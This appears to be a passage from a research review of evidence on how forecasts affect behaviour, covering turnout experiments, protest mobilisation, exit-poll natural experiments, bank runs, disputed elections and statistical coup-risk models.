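Charts can also change how close a race looks. In the midterm study, Yang and colleagues built a forecasting website and randomly assigned each visitor one of four displays. The first showed 100 dots, each representing a possible result, and the second showed a separate band of likely vote shares for each candidate. The third was a pair of dot charts, and the fourth was an animation of balls falling through pegs. The study began with 1,327 people in 15 states, of whom 1,020 saw a forecast before the election and 884 returned afterwards.

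On election day, estimated intention to vote was 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw the two bands than among people who saw the single dot chart. When people explained their intentions, 29% of answers from the first group mentioned that votes matter in a close race, compared with 11% from the second. Two overlapping bands may simply look more like a close contest. The researchers did not ask about intentions before people saw a forecast, so the study cannot show whether forecasts raised or lowered them overall. Participants were also unusually likely to report voting. Of those who returned, 77% said they had voted, compared with a national turnout of 46%.

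The forecasts affected feelings more clearly. When the forecast favoured a Democrat, people reported more positive emotions after seeing it, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, and fewer negative ones, by 0.30. When it favoured a Republican, negative emotions hardly changed. Trust in forecasts rose by 0.50 points when the forecast favoured a Democrat and by 0.82 when it favoured a Republican. The website's forecast picked the wrong winner only in Nevada, where people's trust in its competence was just 0.28 points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been after a correct forecast. Forecasters may therefore keep much of their influence after a mistake, although a single state is weak evidence.

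People may trust one forecast display most but be more encouraged to vote by another. In the first experiment of *In Dice We Trust*, participants could choose which display to use in the next election. By the end, 44% chose a short text that gave the odds as a count, such as "wins 85 in 100 outcomes", while 37% chose the dot chart and 18% the bands. To correct for people's tendency to treat likely outcomes as certain, Yang and colleagues also tried making the forecast look roughly twice as uncertain as it was. This had little effect on trust and no clear effect on voting.

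The only evidence that a forecast's format changes behaviour comes from games. In Westwood and colleagues' game, people voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. In *In Dice We Trust*, people whose candidate had a 45% chance voted 65% of the time when they saw the forecast as a dot chart and 50% of the time when they saw it as text. None of these experiments measured votes in a real election, which would require a field experiment.

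### Market odds and doubts about the count

None of these experiments showed participants prediction-market prices. A market price gives the chance of winning, usually with no vote share beside it, so readers may well mistake it for a poll. Before the 2026 US midterms, Fortune (2026) reported that election administrators were discussing how to explain to the public that market odds are neither polls nor vote counts.

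Forecasts may affect trust in elections as well as turnout. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports a survey in which over a third of likely voters said they would trust an election less if the result didn't match the market odds. If the odds are well calibrated, a candidate with a 70% chance of winning should lose three times in ten. Voters who find those losses suspicious would be easier to persuade that someone had stolen the election. People may not react as they say they would in a survey, but the answers suggest that an accurate forecast could contribute to a disputed election without changing any votes.

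Explaining the vote count as it happens may slightly reduce belief in fraud. In *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a web page to show how totals change as officials count more ballots, and used it with real results during the 2024 presidential election. Belief that there was evidence of fraud was slightly lower among the 308 people who saw the page. In interviews, participants disagreed about whether live forecasts were useful.

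## Field experiments on turnout at elections and protests

Public records in the United States show who voted, though not for whom. Researchers can therefore give people different information before a real election and check afterwards whether each person voted. No such record exists for protests, so researchers usually have to ask people whether they went.

### Close and lopsided polls

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017, *One in a Million*) ran two experiments during elections for governor. In 2010 they surveyed 6,705 registered voters in 13 states in the two weeks before the vote. For each state they picked two real recent polls, one showing a narrow lead (2.3 points on average) and one a wide lead (16.3 points on average), and showed each person one of the two at random.

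People who saw a close poll predicted a margin 2.8 points narrower than people who saw a lopsided one did. They also thought it 2.5 points more likely that fewer than 100 votes would separate the candidates. But 71.9% of those who saw a close poll voted, compared with 72.1% of those who saw a lopsided one. The close poll also had no clear effect on whether people said they would vote immediately after seeing it, so forgetting the poll by election day probably doesn't explain the result.

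Voters who weighed the pros and cons of voting using their own estimates of how close the race would be should have reacted. Before seeing a poll, the median voter put the chance of a result within 100 votes at 10%, although only one of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950 had been that close. In such a race, one vote has very roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive, so raising the chance of such a race by 2.5 points raises a voter's chance of being decisive by about 1 in 4,000. That increase is worth $250 to a voter who values the right result at $1 million. Perhaps people do not act on the probabilities they give in surveys. Many of the answers were round numbers such as 10%, 20% or 50%.

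The 2010 experiment was too small to exclude a modest effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the effect of a change in beliefs of this size runs from a drop in turnout of about 1.5 points to a rise of about 1.8. In 2014, Gerber and colleagues therefore mailed postcards to about 80,000 households in seven states, with roughly 125,000 registered voters. Turnout was 53.8% among people whose postcard showed a close poll and 53.5% among those whose postcard showed a lopsided one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.8 points. The postcards also gave either a high or a low expert forecast of how many people would vote. People who saw the low forecast voted slightly less often, even though each vote counts for more in a small electorate, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

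This second result is a precise estimate of the effect of sending postcards, but a much less precise estimate of the effect of changing beliefs, because nobody knows how many people read the postcards. The close and lopsided polls were also only 7.4 points apart on average. In the 2010 survey, a gap of 14 points between polls moved the predicted margin by 2.8 points. At the same rate, the postcards would have moved it by about 1.5 points even if everyone had read them. In the study, published in 2020, Gerber and colleagues cautioned that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs.

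### A telephone message that raised turnout

Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their experiment in seven states used telephone messages that described a class of contests as decided by either fewer or more votes. The "fewer votes" message led to higher turnout than either the "more votes" message or a standard election reminder.

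Biggers and colleagues argue that a poll about a particular race can change voters' beliefs about more than how close the race is. For example, a wide lead may convince voters that the leading candidate is better, which gives them more reason to vote just as their votes become less likely to matter. The two effects could cancel out. A message about contests in general avoids this problem. It also uses numbers of votes, which may make the value of a single vote clearer than a percentage does.

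The telephone may have helped, since a call is harder to overlook than a postcard, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Gerber and colleagues describe an earlier telephone experiment by Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler, conducted before a special election for a Massachusetts legislative seat where the previous vote had ended in a tie. Callers told some voters about the tie and said the new race would probably be close too. This had no detectable effect on turnout, except perhaps among people who usually vote. But the study reached only 936 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. The postcard results are also consistent with an increase of up to 0.8 points, so a small real effect could explain all these findings.

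The polls are a better guide than the telephone messages to the effect of a published election forecast, because a forecast is always about a particular race. But the polls gave vote shares, which also had no detectable effect on turnout in the voting game that Westwood and colleagues ran. A lopsided chance of winning did reduce turnout in that game, so a field experiment with win probabilities might find an effect that Gerber and colleagues did not.

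Neither the survey nor the postcards reached enough people to give the campaigns a reason to react. A prominent forecast of a close race might attract money, canvassers and news coverage, which all tend to be more plentiful in close elections. In the 13 states of the 2010 study, turnout was about 2.6 percentage points higher when the final margin was ten points narrower. Combining their two experiments, Gerber and colleagues estimate that voters' perceptions of closeness explain at most 13% of the relationship between closeness and turnout. If they are right, a public forecast would affect turnout more through what parties and journalists do than through voters' own calculations.

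### Students and the march in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's democracy movement held a march every 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China in 1997. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the 2016 march with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. A week before the march, they asked students whether they planned to go and to estimate what share of the other participants in the study planned to. About 17% said they would go or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

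The same true figure raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. Students who had guessed too low and then learned the figure expected 4.5 points more of their fellow students to march than similar students who had not learned it. Among those who had guessed too high, learning the figure reduced expected attendance by 9.5 points. The numbers who marched, worked out from the percentages in the study, were:

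| First guess | Learned the 17% figure | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Marching was a strategic substitute for these students, meaning that they were less likely to march when they expected more others to. Learning that more students planned to march than they had thought reduced attendance by 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.4 to a rise of 0.2). Learning that fewer planned to march than they had thought raised attendance by 6.4 points (2.7 to 10.0).

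The result is based on only 37 marchers, and the larger effect depends on a comparison group of 113 students in which only one marched. If that group had marched at the 3.5% rate of the other comparison group, the effect would have been below four percentage points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Students who took the figure as a sign of the movement's popularity, or who wanted to please the researchers, would have been more likely to march after learning that many others planned to. Either reaction would have hidden the pattern that Cantoni and colleagues found.

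Self-reports are another weakness. In the 2010 American study, 84% of people said they had voted, while official records showed that 72% had. Cantoni and colleagues tested whether students were candid about politics by comparing direct questions with a method that hid each person's answer. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same either way, but 22% of students openly supported violence in pursuit of political rights, compared with about 39% when their answers were hidden. Students probably answered honestly about attending a peaceful march, but the same survey would be a poor way to measure participation in a riot.

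Students may have stayed away from a larger march because they could leave the work to others and because they thought a larger crowd made both success and a government crackdown more likely. A small march may also have appealed to them because it gave them a better chance to show their commitment. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with more extreme views than other marchers' friends.

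Cantoni and colleagues do not expect the finding to hold everywhere, because Hong Kong in 2016 had a long-running movement and a government that still protected rights of association and expression. They think people are more likely to want safety in numbers at a single protest that will end with either the fall of a dictator or the defeat of the movement. An uprising or a mutiny looks more like that case, so the Hong Kong result gives little reason to think that a high forecast would discourage soldiers from joining a mutiny.

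### Climate strikes in Germany

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, used almost the same design before the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. Their sample was 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, many of whom did not intend to protest. Two weeks before the strike, about a third said they would go or probably would. A random two-thirds of the sample later learned the exact figure for their city. Learning it raised expected attendance by 4.2 points among people who had guessed too low and reduced it by 5.5 points among those who had guessed too high.

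About 11% later said they had taken part. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimate that a person's likelihood of going fell by 0.67 percentage points for each additional percentage point of the others they expected to attend, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.1. They assume that the information affected attendance only by changing people's expectations of turnout. Technical problems delayed the final survey until December, so some people may have misremembered whether they took part.

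People who expected high attendance were slightly more likely to take part, perhaps because enthusiasts tend to think that others share their enthusiasm. Without the experiment, a researcher who had only asked people about their expectations and their attendance could have wrongly concluded that forecasts of high turnout draw crowds.

The estimate also gives a rough idea of how turnout would respond to a published forecast. On average, people expected 26% of those surveyed to attend, far more than the 11% who did. If the estimated effect applies to any change in expectations and everyone believes the forecast, publishing 11% would have raised attendance to about 21%, making the forecast wrong even though 11% was the right figure without it. On the same assumptions, the forecast that would have proved correct after publication was about 17%, or between 14% and 19% given the uncertainty in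 the estimate. These changes in expectations are larger than those in the experiment, so the figures are only illustrations.

When the study appeared in a journal, Universität Hamburg (2023) quoted Perino's advice that organisers "should be careful not to exaggerate the predicted number of participants". This is sound advice for organisers trying to mobilise people like those in the sample, but it would be a mistake for some other movements.

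### Opposite reactions on the left and right

In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) studied two same-day demonstrations by supporters of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and left-wing counterprotesters, in Berlin in May 2018 and in Erfurt a year later. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 567 likely right-wing protesters and 897 likely left-wing ones.

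Each participant saw a turnout forecast for each side, either 5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin and either 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt. Hager and colleagues had collected these estimates from people familiar with the organisers, including police, journalists and academics, and assigned the high and low figures at random. They then asked participants how likely they were to attend. The table gives the effect of a high forecast compared with a low one, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

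| High forecast for | Right-wing supporters | Left-wing supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Their own side | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.03) | +0.17 (0.02 to 0.32) |
| The opposing side | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | +0.08 (−0.08 to 0.23) |

A forecast of high turnout for their own side reduced the share of right-wing supporters who intended to go by 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of left-wing supporters who did by 5.8 points. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group, but the intervals are wide, and for left-wing supporters they include an effect as large as that of the forecast for their own side.

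These results measure intentions, and the evidence on attendance is much weaker. Hager and colleagues asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. In Berlin, a high turnout forecast for their own side made left-wing supporters more likely to send a photograph, by 0.19 standard deviations, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. Right-wing supporters became less likely to send one, by 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

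Hager and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sides to social motives. The left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested and were more likely to find protests fun, and the Berlin counterprotest included a procession organised by the city's nightclubs. Left-wing protesters could also expect more approval. In a national survey, 43% of people said they would praise the Berlin counterprotesters, while 20% would praise the AfD's protesters and 54% would scorn them. Hager and colleagues proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and left-wing and right-wing supporters differ in other ways that the survey did not measure.

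The effect of a forecast also seems to depend on whether people have protested before. A high forecast reduced the intention to attend by 0.4 standard deviations among AfD supporters who had not protested before, but had little effect on those who had. If that pattern is general, forecasts would mostly affect newcomers, and a movement's committed core would turn out anyway.

Free-riding also occurs outside the right and outside street protest. In *Political Activists as Freeriders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues report an experiment with a major European party during a national election. When canvassers learned that more of their peers planned to canvass than they had thought, they canvassed less themselves.

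Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that people are more likely to protest when they expect others to, which makes their decisions strategic complements. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a study of Chile's 2011 student protests by Felipe González, who found that students were more likely to skip school on national protest days when others in their network did. They also cite a study of mobile phones and protest across Africa that fits the same pattern. Cantoni and colleagues point out that such studies cannot isolate the effect of expected turnout, because people also learn from friends and by phone where to meet and how bad conditions are. Even so, the reaction to a forecast clearly varies from one movement to another, and it is wrong to claim that forecasts of unrest generally increase it.

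### People who stay at home

A large protest may influence people who did not attend, and so affect the next protest. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) ran two survey field experiments around a German national election to see how people react to news that thousands have protested (*The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*). Learning about the turnout made people think the climate movement was more effective, especially those who were already more involved. It did not change their views on the environment or how they intended to vote.

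People who believe that protest works could be more likely to join the next march, or they could decide that the movement can manage without them. The experiments did not measure attendance, so they do not show which is more likely. They do suggest that a forecast of a large crowd would mainly change what people think the movement can achieve, and would win few new supporters for its cause.

### When everyone hears the forecast

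In all the protest experiments conducted before an event, people received a message privately and had little reason to think that others were reacting to it too. If the evening news forecasts a larger crowd than people expected, however, each potential marcher may realise that the same forecast will persuade others to stay at home. Given the reaction that Jarke-Neuert and colleagues estimated, a forecast of ten extra percentage points of turnout would raise expected turnout by only about six points once people allowed for each other's responses. Where people prefer large crowds, as the left-wing activists did, the same reasoning would make the forecast more powerful. Experiments with private messages therefore probably overstate the effect of a public forecast in movements where the prospect of a large crowd keeps people at home, and understate it where that prospect draws them out.

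People would also hear more than one public forecast. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned to march but only 3% did, so anyone who treated the 17% as a forecast would have reason to discount the next forecast. In contrast, the laboratory players who followed random forecasts had just seen six in a row come true. No field experiment has yet shown protesters a series of forecasts and let them learn how reliable the forecasts are.

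The messages also gave the size of a crowd, which most forecasts of unrest do not. Someone who would join a crowd of 10,000 might stay home after reading that there is a 40% chance of mass unrest, because that suggests violence. Others might take the same forecast as a sign that the government is losing control and that protest is now worth the risk.

None of the experiments involved a violent protest, and a researcher could not ethically send people to one. People in Hong Kong and Germany could also stay at home and lose nothing if the movement won, whereas a soldier whose unit is ordered to fire on a crowd cannot avoid taking part so easily.

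## Natural experiments from exit polls, bank runs and disputed elections

Researchers cannot show a national forecast to a random half of a country, but in a natural experiment an accident can stand in for random assignment. For example, a television network may announce a result while some people are still voting, or a forecaster may publish the wrong odds for a few minutes because of a faulty model. One advantage over experiments that use postcards or telephone calls is that people hear the news in public and know that others have heard it too. But the groups may differ in other ways because nobody assigned them at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

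### French voters who already knew the result

Until 2005, France's overseas territories voted for president on the same Sunday as the mainland. Five of them are west of France, in the Americas and the Pacific. French television announced the result at 8 p.m. in Paris, which was early afternoon in the Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia. The announcement was based on exit polls and early counts, and was usually within about 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. The five territories had only about 1.5% of the electorate, so the contest was already decided before most people there voted. Since 2005 they have voted on Saturday, before anyone knows the result.

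Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) used this change in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* to measure how knowing the result affects turnout. Their simplest comparison is with the territories east of the mainland, where people voted without knowing the result both before and after the reform.

| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West of the mainland | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
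| East of the mainland | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

The eastern territories indicate how much turnout would have risen without the reform. Subtracting their rise from the rise in the western territories gives ten points using rounded figures, or 11 using unrounded ones. The paper's abstract gives 11 and its conclusion gives 12, which Westwood and colleagues later repeated. Morton and colleagues' estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points, depending on which elections and places they compared and how they weighted them. The simplest comparison covers just nine territories, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 points.

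The reform also moved voting from Sunday to Saturday, which might have raised turnout by itself. Morton and colleagues therefore looked at parliamentary elections, in which the mainland result doesn't decide who represents an overseas district. After the reform, turnout in those elections rose about four points more in the west than in the east. The interval around that difference runs from about −6 to 14 points, so chance could explain it, but the check can't rule out another cause for part of the effect.

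An ordinary forecast would probably keep fewer people at home, because even a 95% chance of winning leaves some doubt, whereas the western voters were nearly certain of the result. Even so, 46% of them voted in 2002, and few can have hoped to decide the election.

Morton and colleagues also report that knowing the result produced bandwagon voting. Before the reform, the western territories tended to favour the mainland's leading candidate more strongly when that candidate's lead was larger, but afterwards the relationship reversed. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on turnout because, although it comes from 60 results, there were only four mainland margins to compare after the reform. Two were Nicolas Sarkozy's larger leads in 2007, and two were François Hollande's smaller leads in 2012. The same reversal would appear if the territories simply liked Hollande better. Even a real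 bandwagon effect might mean only that the loser's supporters stayed at home, not that people changed their vote, and the two can't be told apart in these data.

### Early calls on American television

Shortly after 8 p.m. Eastern time on election night in 1980, NBC announced that Ronald Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter, while people were still voting in 190 of the 435 congressional districts. In *Scooping the Voters?*, Delli Carpini (1984) compared each district's turnout with its own average over four presidential elections. Turnout was 2.1 points below average in districts where voting had finished and 3.2 points below in those where it had not, a gap of 1.1 points. Estimates from earlier studies had ranged from no effect to a drop of 6% to 12%.

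A smaller effect than in France makes sense because many Americans had already voted when NBC made its announcement, and many who voted later had not heard the news. Americans also had other offices to vote for, while a French presidential ballot has only one contest. Carter conceded before voting ended in the West, so Delli Carpini could not separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the concession.

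The call may have mattered most in the other contests. In districts where people were still voting, Democratic candidates for Congress lost ground and Republicans gained it, a combined swing of 4.7 points compared with the rest of the country. Fourteen races were closer than that, though Delli Carpini's finer estimate was that the call could have decided between five and seven. James Corman of California, a Democrat who lost by 752 votes, blamed his defeat on Democrats who stayed at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Media Mull Their Rush to Judgment*. The swing is less certain than the fall in turnout. Delli Carpini also found that Republican candidates for Congress seemed to do worse the longer voting continued after the call, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the call had helped them.

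In 2000 the networks wrongly called Florida for Al Gore. According to the media watchdog FAIR, the first calls came 11 minutes before voting ended in the state's western Panhandle, which is in a different time zone. Lott (2005), in *The impact of early media election calls on Republican voting rates*, found an unusually large drop in Republican voting there and little change among other voters. But according to a statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, networks had also been telling viewers that all of Florida's polling places were closed when 361 were still open. Lott argues that this mistake would have discouraged voters of every party, so the early call better explains the pattern.

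The political scientist Henry Brady rejected that conclusion. The call could cost George W. Bush a vote only if it reached a supporter who had not yet voted, still had time to, and gave up because of it. If polling places were open for 12 hours and people arrived at a steady rate, only about 1.5% of voters would have come in the last 11 minutes, and most of those would already have been on their way or in line. *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006) says that this kind of check effectively rules out a large loss. The same check is useful for coups. Before concluding that a forecast caused a mutiny, a researcher should ask how many officers could have heard it in time to change their plans.

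### A faulty forecast on election night

On the morning of the 2018 midterm elections, FiveThirtyEight gave Republicans a 12.5% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, according to Mediaite's *Nate Silver Calls Timeout on Election Forecast as 538 Model Moves Drastically* (2018). At about 8:15 that evening, its live forecast jumped to 60% because the model gave too much weight to partial counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds of a Republican House on the prediction market PredictIt passed 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (0.02 to 0.04 percentage points). A rise of three basis points lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 0.25%. Financial experts thought that traders expected a Republican House to increase inflation by spending more and taxing less. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method.

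This is closer to an experiment than the usual case, in which odds and events move together, because the Republicans' real chances had not risen to 60%. Little else was happening in the United States, and the only open market was in London, where it was one in the morning. But traders could see the same partial counts as FiveThirtyEight and may have misread them independently. A small market is also easy to move, and Treasury trading is usually much thinner overnight, according to a post about election night in 2016 on Liberty Street Economics (2018), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The evidence would be more convincing if a minute-by-minute record showed PredictIt and bond prices following the forecast up and then back down.

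At most, the episode links a forecast to prices. It is not evidence that the forecast changed any votes, and most Americans had already voted. A similar error in a coup forecast could do more damage, because people who had moved their savings abroad might not bring them back after the forecasters apologised.

### IndyMac's weak finances and a senator's letter

Senator Charles Schumer's letter about IndyMac became public on 26 June 2008. The trade publication HousingWire reported that customers withdrew about $100 million over the following Friday and Saturday, which the bank said was about 0.5% of its deposits. In 11 business days they withdrew more than $1.3 billion. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), closed it on 11 July and named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause. Schumer replied that the letter contained "no new revelations" and that the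 government was "blaming the fire on the person who called 9-1-1" (Sun Journal, 2008).

Both sides had reputations to protect, so the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) is a more reliable source. It puts the withdrawals at $1.55 billion, which was less than 8% of deposits by the bank's own figures. IndyMac held $10.7 billion in mortgages it had been unable to sell. In March 2008, three months before the letter, an analysis at the federal deposit insurer found that the bank needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion in new investment to survive.

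One official at the regulator told the inspectors that the letter had driven away potential investors, including a firm that might have put in about $1 billion. The head of that firm said it had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision. The inspectors concluded that the run affected when IndyMac failed, but that the bank would probably have failed anyway.

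Whether the letter was self-fulfilling therefore depends on the period considered. It probably made failure in July much more likely, but may have made little difference to the chance of failure by the end of the year. Similarly, a coup forecast that hurries plotters who would have acted anyway raises the risk of a coup within the month but not necessarily within the year, so a researcher who looked only at the period the forecast covered would overstate the harm.

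### Silicon Valley Bank and Twitter

With a single bank, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. The panic of March 2023 involved many banks, so researchers could compare banks with similar finances. It began at Silicon Valley Bank, whose bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. Its depositors were mostly venture capitalists and founders of start-ups, and many announced on Twitter that they were taking their money out, according to American Banker's *Twitter helped kill Silicon Valley Bank. Are other banks at risk?*

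*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used records of payments between banks to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Only two of them failed. The others replaced the withdrawn deposits by borrowing and by paying depositors higher interest rates. Banks with weak balance sheets were more likely to suffer a run, but many equally weak banks did not suffer one. The banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded.

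A falling share price is a signal every depositor can see, so this pattern fits the idea of a run as a coordination game. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues list coordination through public signals among the causes, alongside solvency and the concentration of deposits in few hands. But publicly traded banks may also have had different customers, and a few large depositors accounted for most of the withdrawals.

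*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) measured each bank's exposure to Twitter before the panic, so the run could not have caused the differences in exposure. During the run, shares in highly exposed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their value than other banks' shares. A June 2023 version had put the gap at 6.6 points for the most exposed third. Among banks that were already vulnerable, those with more exposure also had larger withdrawals. But Twitter users did not choose their banks at random, and a bank whose customers talk to each other online may be more prone to runs even when Twitter is unavailable.

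Hour by hour, a burst of attention on Twitter predicted further losses, but a negative tone did not make the run worse. Widely shared posts mattered most. This is consistent with depositors caring more about how many others had seen a post than about what it said. Rumours written by AI systems could spread in the same way.

These runs resemble a mutiny more than Merton's queue of factory workers does, in that a few people with a great deal at stake, many of whom knew each other, decided the outcome within days. But acting too early is far more dangerous for an officer, who may be shot, than for a depositor, who loses almost nothing by moving money. The finding that equally weak banks met different outcomes applies to political crises better than any estimate of how fast people react. It suggests that a public signal can help determine which of several fragile governments faces a crisis.

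### When the result contradicts the forecast

Exit polls can also affect what people do after an election, because they give people a figure to compare with the official count. In Ukraine's presidential runoff in November 2004, a large exit poll put Viktor Yushchenko well ahead, but the authorities declared Viktor Yanukovych the winner by about three points. Huge crowds occupied the centre of Kyiv for weeks. The Supreme Court annulled the result because of fraud, and Yushchenko won a new vote in December. The exit poll was only one reason for the protests, since observers had reported fraud at polling stations and the opposition had prepared to protest before the vote.

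In Bolivia's 2019 presidential election, the surprise came from a partial count. President Evo Morales needed a lead of ten points to avoid a runoff. On election night, officials stopped updating the preliminary results when his lead was below eight points. When they resumed a day later, it was about ten. Observers from the Organization of American States said the change was hard to explain. After three weeks of protests and police mutinies, the head of the armed forces publicly urged Morales to resign, and he did.

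The researchers Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez later found that they could explain the shift without fraud, mostly because late-counted votes came from different regions and more rural areas. Their analysis does not prove that the election was clean, since the organisation's auditors also reported other irregularities. But it suggests that people can draw the wrong conclusion when a final result differs from what an early count led them to expect. In Ukraine, the suspicious gap did reflect fraud. Protesters had no quick way to tell whether a gap was due to fraud, and they could also misread betting odds on a disputed result.

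Neither case shows how many people would have protested without the poll or the partial count. Both countries were already deeply divided, and many voters expected cheating. Bolivia is still one of the closest cases to a coup in the evidence on forecasts, because a dispute over numbers ended with the army's commander telling the president to resign.

Expecting violence can change an election before any votes are counted. Before Nigeria's 2007 elections, Paul Collier and Pedro Vicente ran a field experiment in which some places received a campaign against electoral violence and others did not. Where the campaign took place, people felt less threatened and turnout rose. The campaign also urged people to resist intimidation by voting, so reduced fear may not fully explain the higher turnout. But if fear does keep people at home, a widely read forecast of violence could help anyone planning to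 intimidate voters, even if no attack followed.

### Bans on publishing polls

Many governments restrict polls because they worry about such effects. In a 2002 survey of 66 countries, 30 banned the publication of opinion polls before elections, for between a day and a month. Morton and colleagues report that 41 of the 59 countries that allowed exit polls prohibited publishing them until voting had ended. France banned opinion polls in the last week of a campaign from 1977, then shortened the ban in 2002 to election day and the day before.

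The French overseas reform is evidence that keeping results from voters can raise turnout, but the result it withheld was practically certain. A ban on polls in the last days of a campaign withholds much less information, so it would probably affect turnout less. It would also deprive voters of polls they could use to avoid wasting their votes.

Such bans are also hard to enforce. Belgian and Swiss media regularly publish French exit polls before voting ends, because French law doesn't bind them. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout in that year's presidential runoff fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after they published. The estimate compares turnout at different times of day with turnout in the first round and in earlier elections. Everyone in France could read the leaked polls, so there was no unexposed group to show how turnout would have changed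 that evening without them.

A ban can also suppress a useful warning. During a Danish referendum, an exit poll suggested that a proposal was about to fail, and turnout rose in the final hours. Some observers concluded that the proposal passed because the poll had prompted supporters to vote, and the Social Democrats called for a ban. If those observers were right, the exit poll was a self-defeating forecast that warned supporters in time to change the result.

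Like a ban on publishing exit polls, a ban on coup forecasts would be incomplete, and it would have fewer benefits. Officers and investors could still read the forecasts on foreign websites, while ordinary citizens would be less likely to see the warning. An officer who heard about the ban might also reasonably wonder what the government feared.

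## Coup and unrest forecasts in use

Statistical coup forecasts have been public since at least 2012, when the political scientist Jay Ulfelder began posting yearly estimates on a blog. He stopped after 2015. *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) listed the chance of a coup attempt in each of 161 countries. The Washington Post carried the article, so officers and ministers in those countries could easily have read it.

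### How forecasters estimate the risk of a coup

Ward and Beger began with a list of coups compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who count only "illegal and overt attempts" by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's leader. Ward and Beger then added data for each country and year, including the type of government, the leader's time in office, past coups, economic growth, infant mortality and access to mobile phones.

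They looked for patterns with two methods, which Beger explains in Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*. Lasso regression gives each fact a weight and shrinks the weights of unhelpful facts, often to zero. A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each of which sorts a random part of the data with a series of simple questions. Each method gave one probability for a successful coup and another for a failed attempt, and Ward and Beger averaged the two methods. They then combined the results with the formula

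P(any attempt) = 1 − (1 − P(success)) × (1 − P(failure)).

The forecast chance of a coup attempt in Turkey was about 10%, combining a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one.

Ward and Beger fitted models to data up to 2006 and tested them on the following ten years. In about 81% of comparisons between a country that had a coup attempt and one that didn't, the models gave the country with the attempt a higher risk. But only about 5% of warnings preceded an attempt, averaged over the possible thresholds for issuing a warning.

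The models contain little about the people who would carry out a coup. Ward and Beger left out military budgets and rival security forces because the records are patchy, and infighting within an army is hard to measure. About 30% of the coup attempts since 1960 are also missing from their data, mostly for lack of economic statistics. A colonel who read the forecast would learn almost nothing about what other colonels were thinking, but might not realise this.

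A newer model, built by master's students at the London School of Economics, covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. According to LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, military influence in government was more than six times as important as the next-best predictor, while growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. One of the students' methods finds the ten past cases most similar to a country in a given year. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of those ten cases were followed by coups, and the country had two coups that year.

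The students also compare each country's risk with its own average. Haiti's score in 2024 was only about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average a few weeks before an event the students count as a coup. If scores follow a bell curve, about nine of the 150 countries would be at least that far above their own average in any year, so one success is weak evidence for the method.

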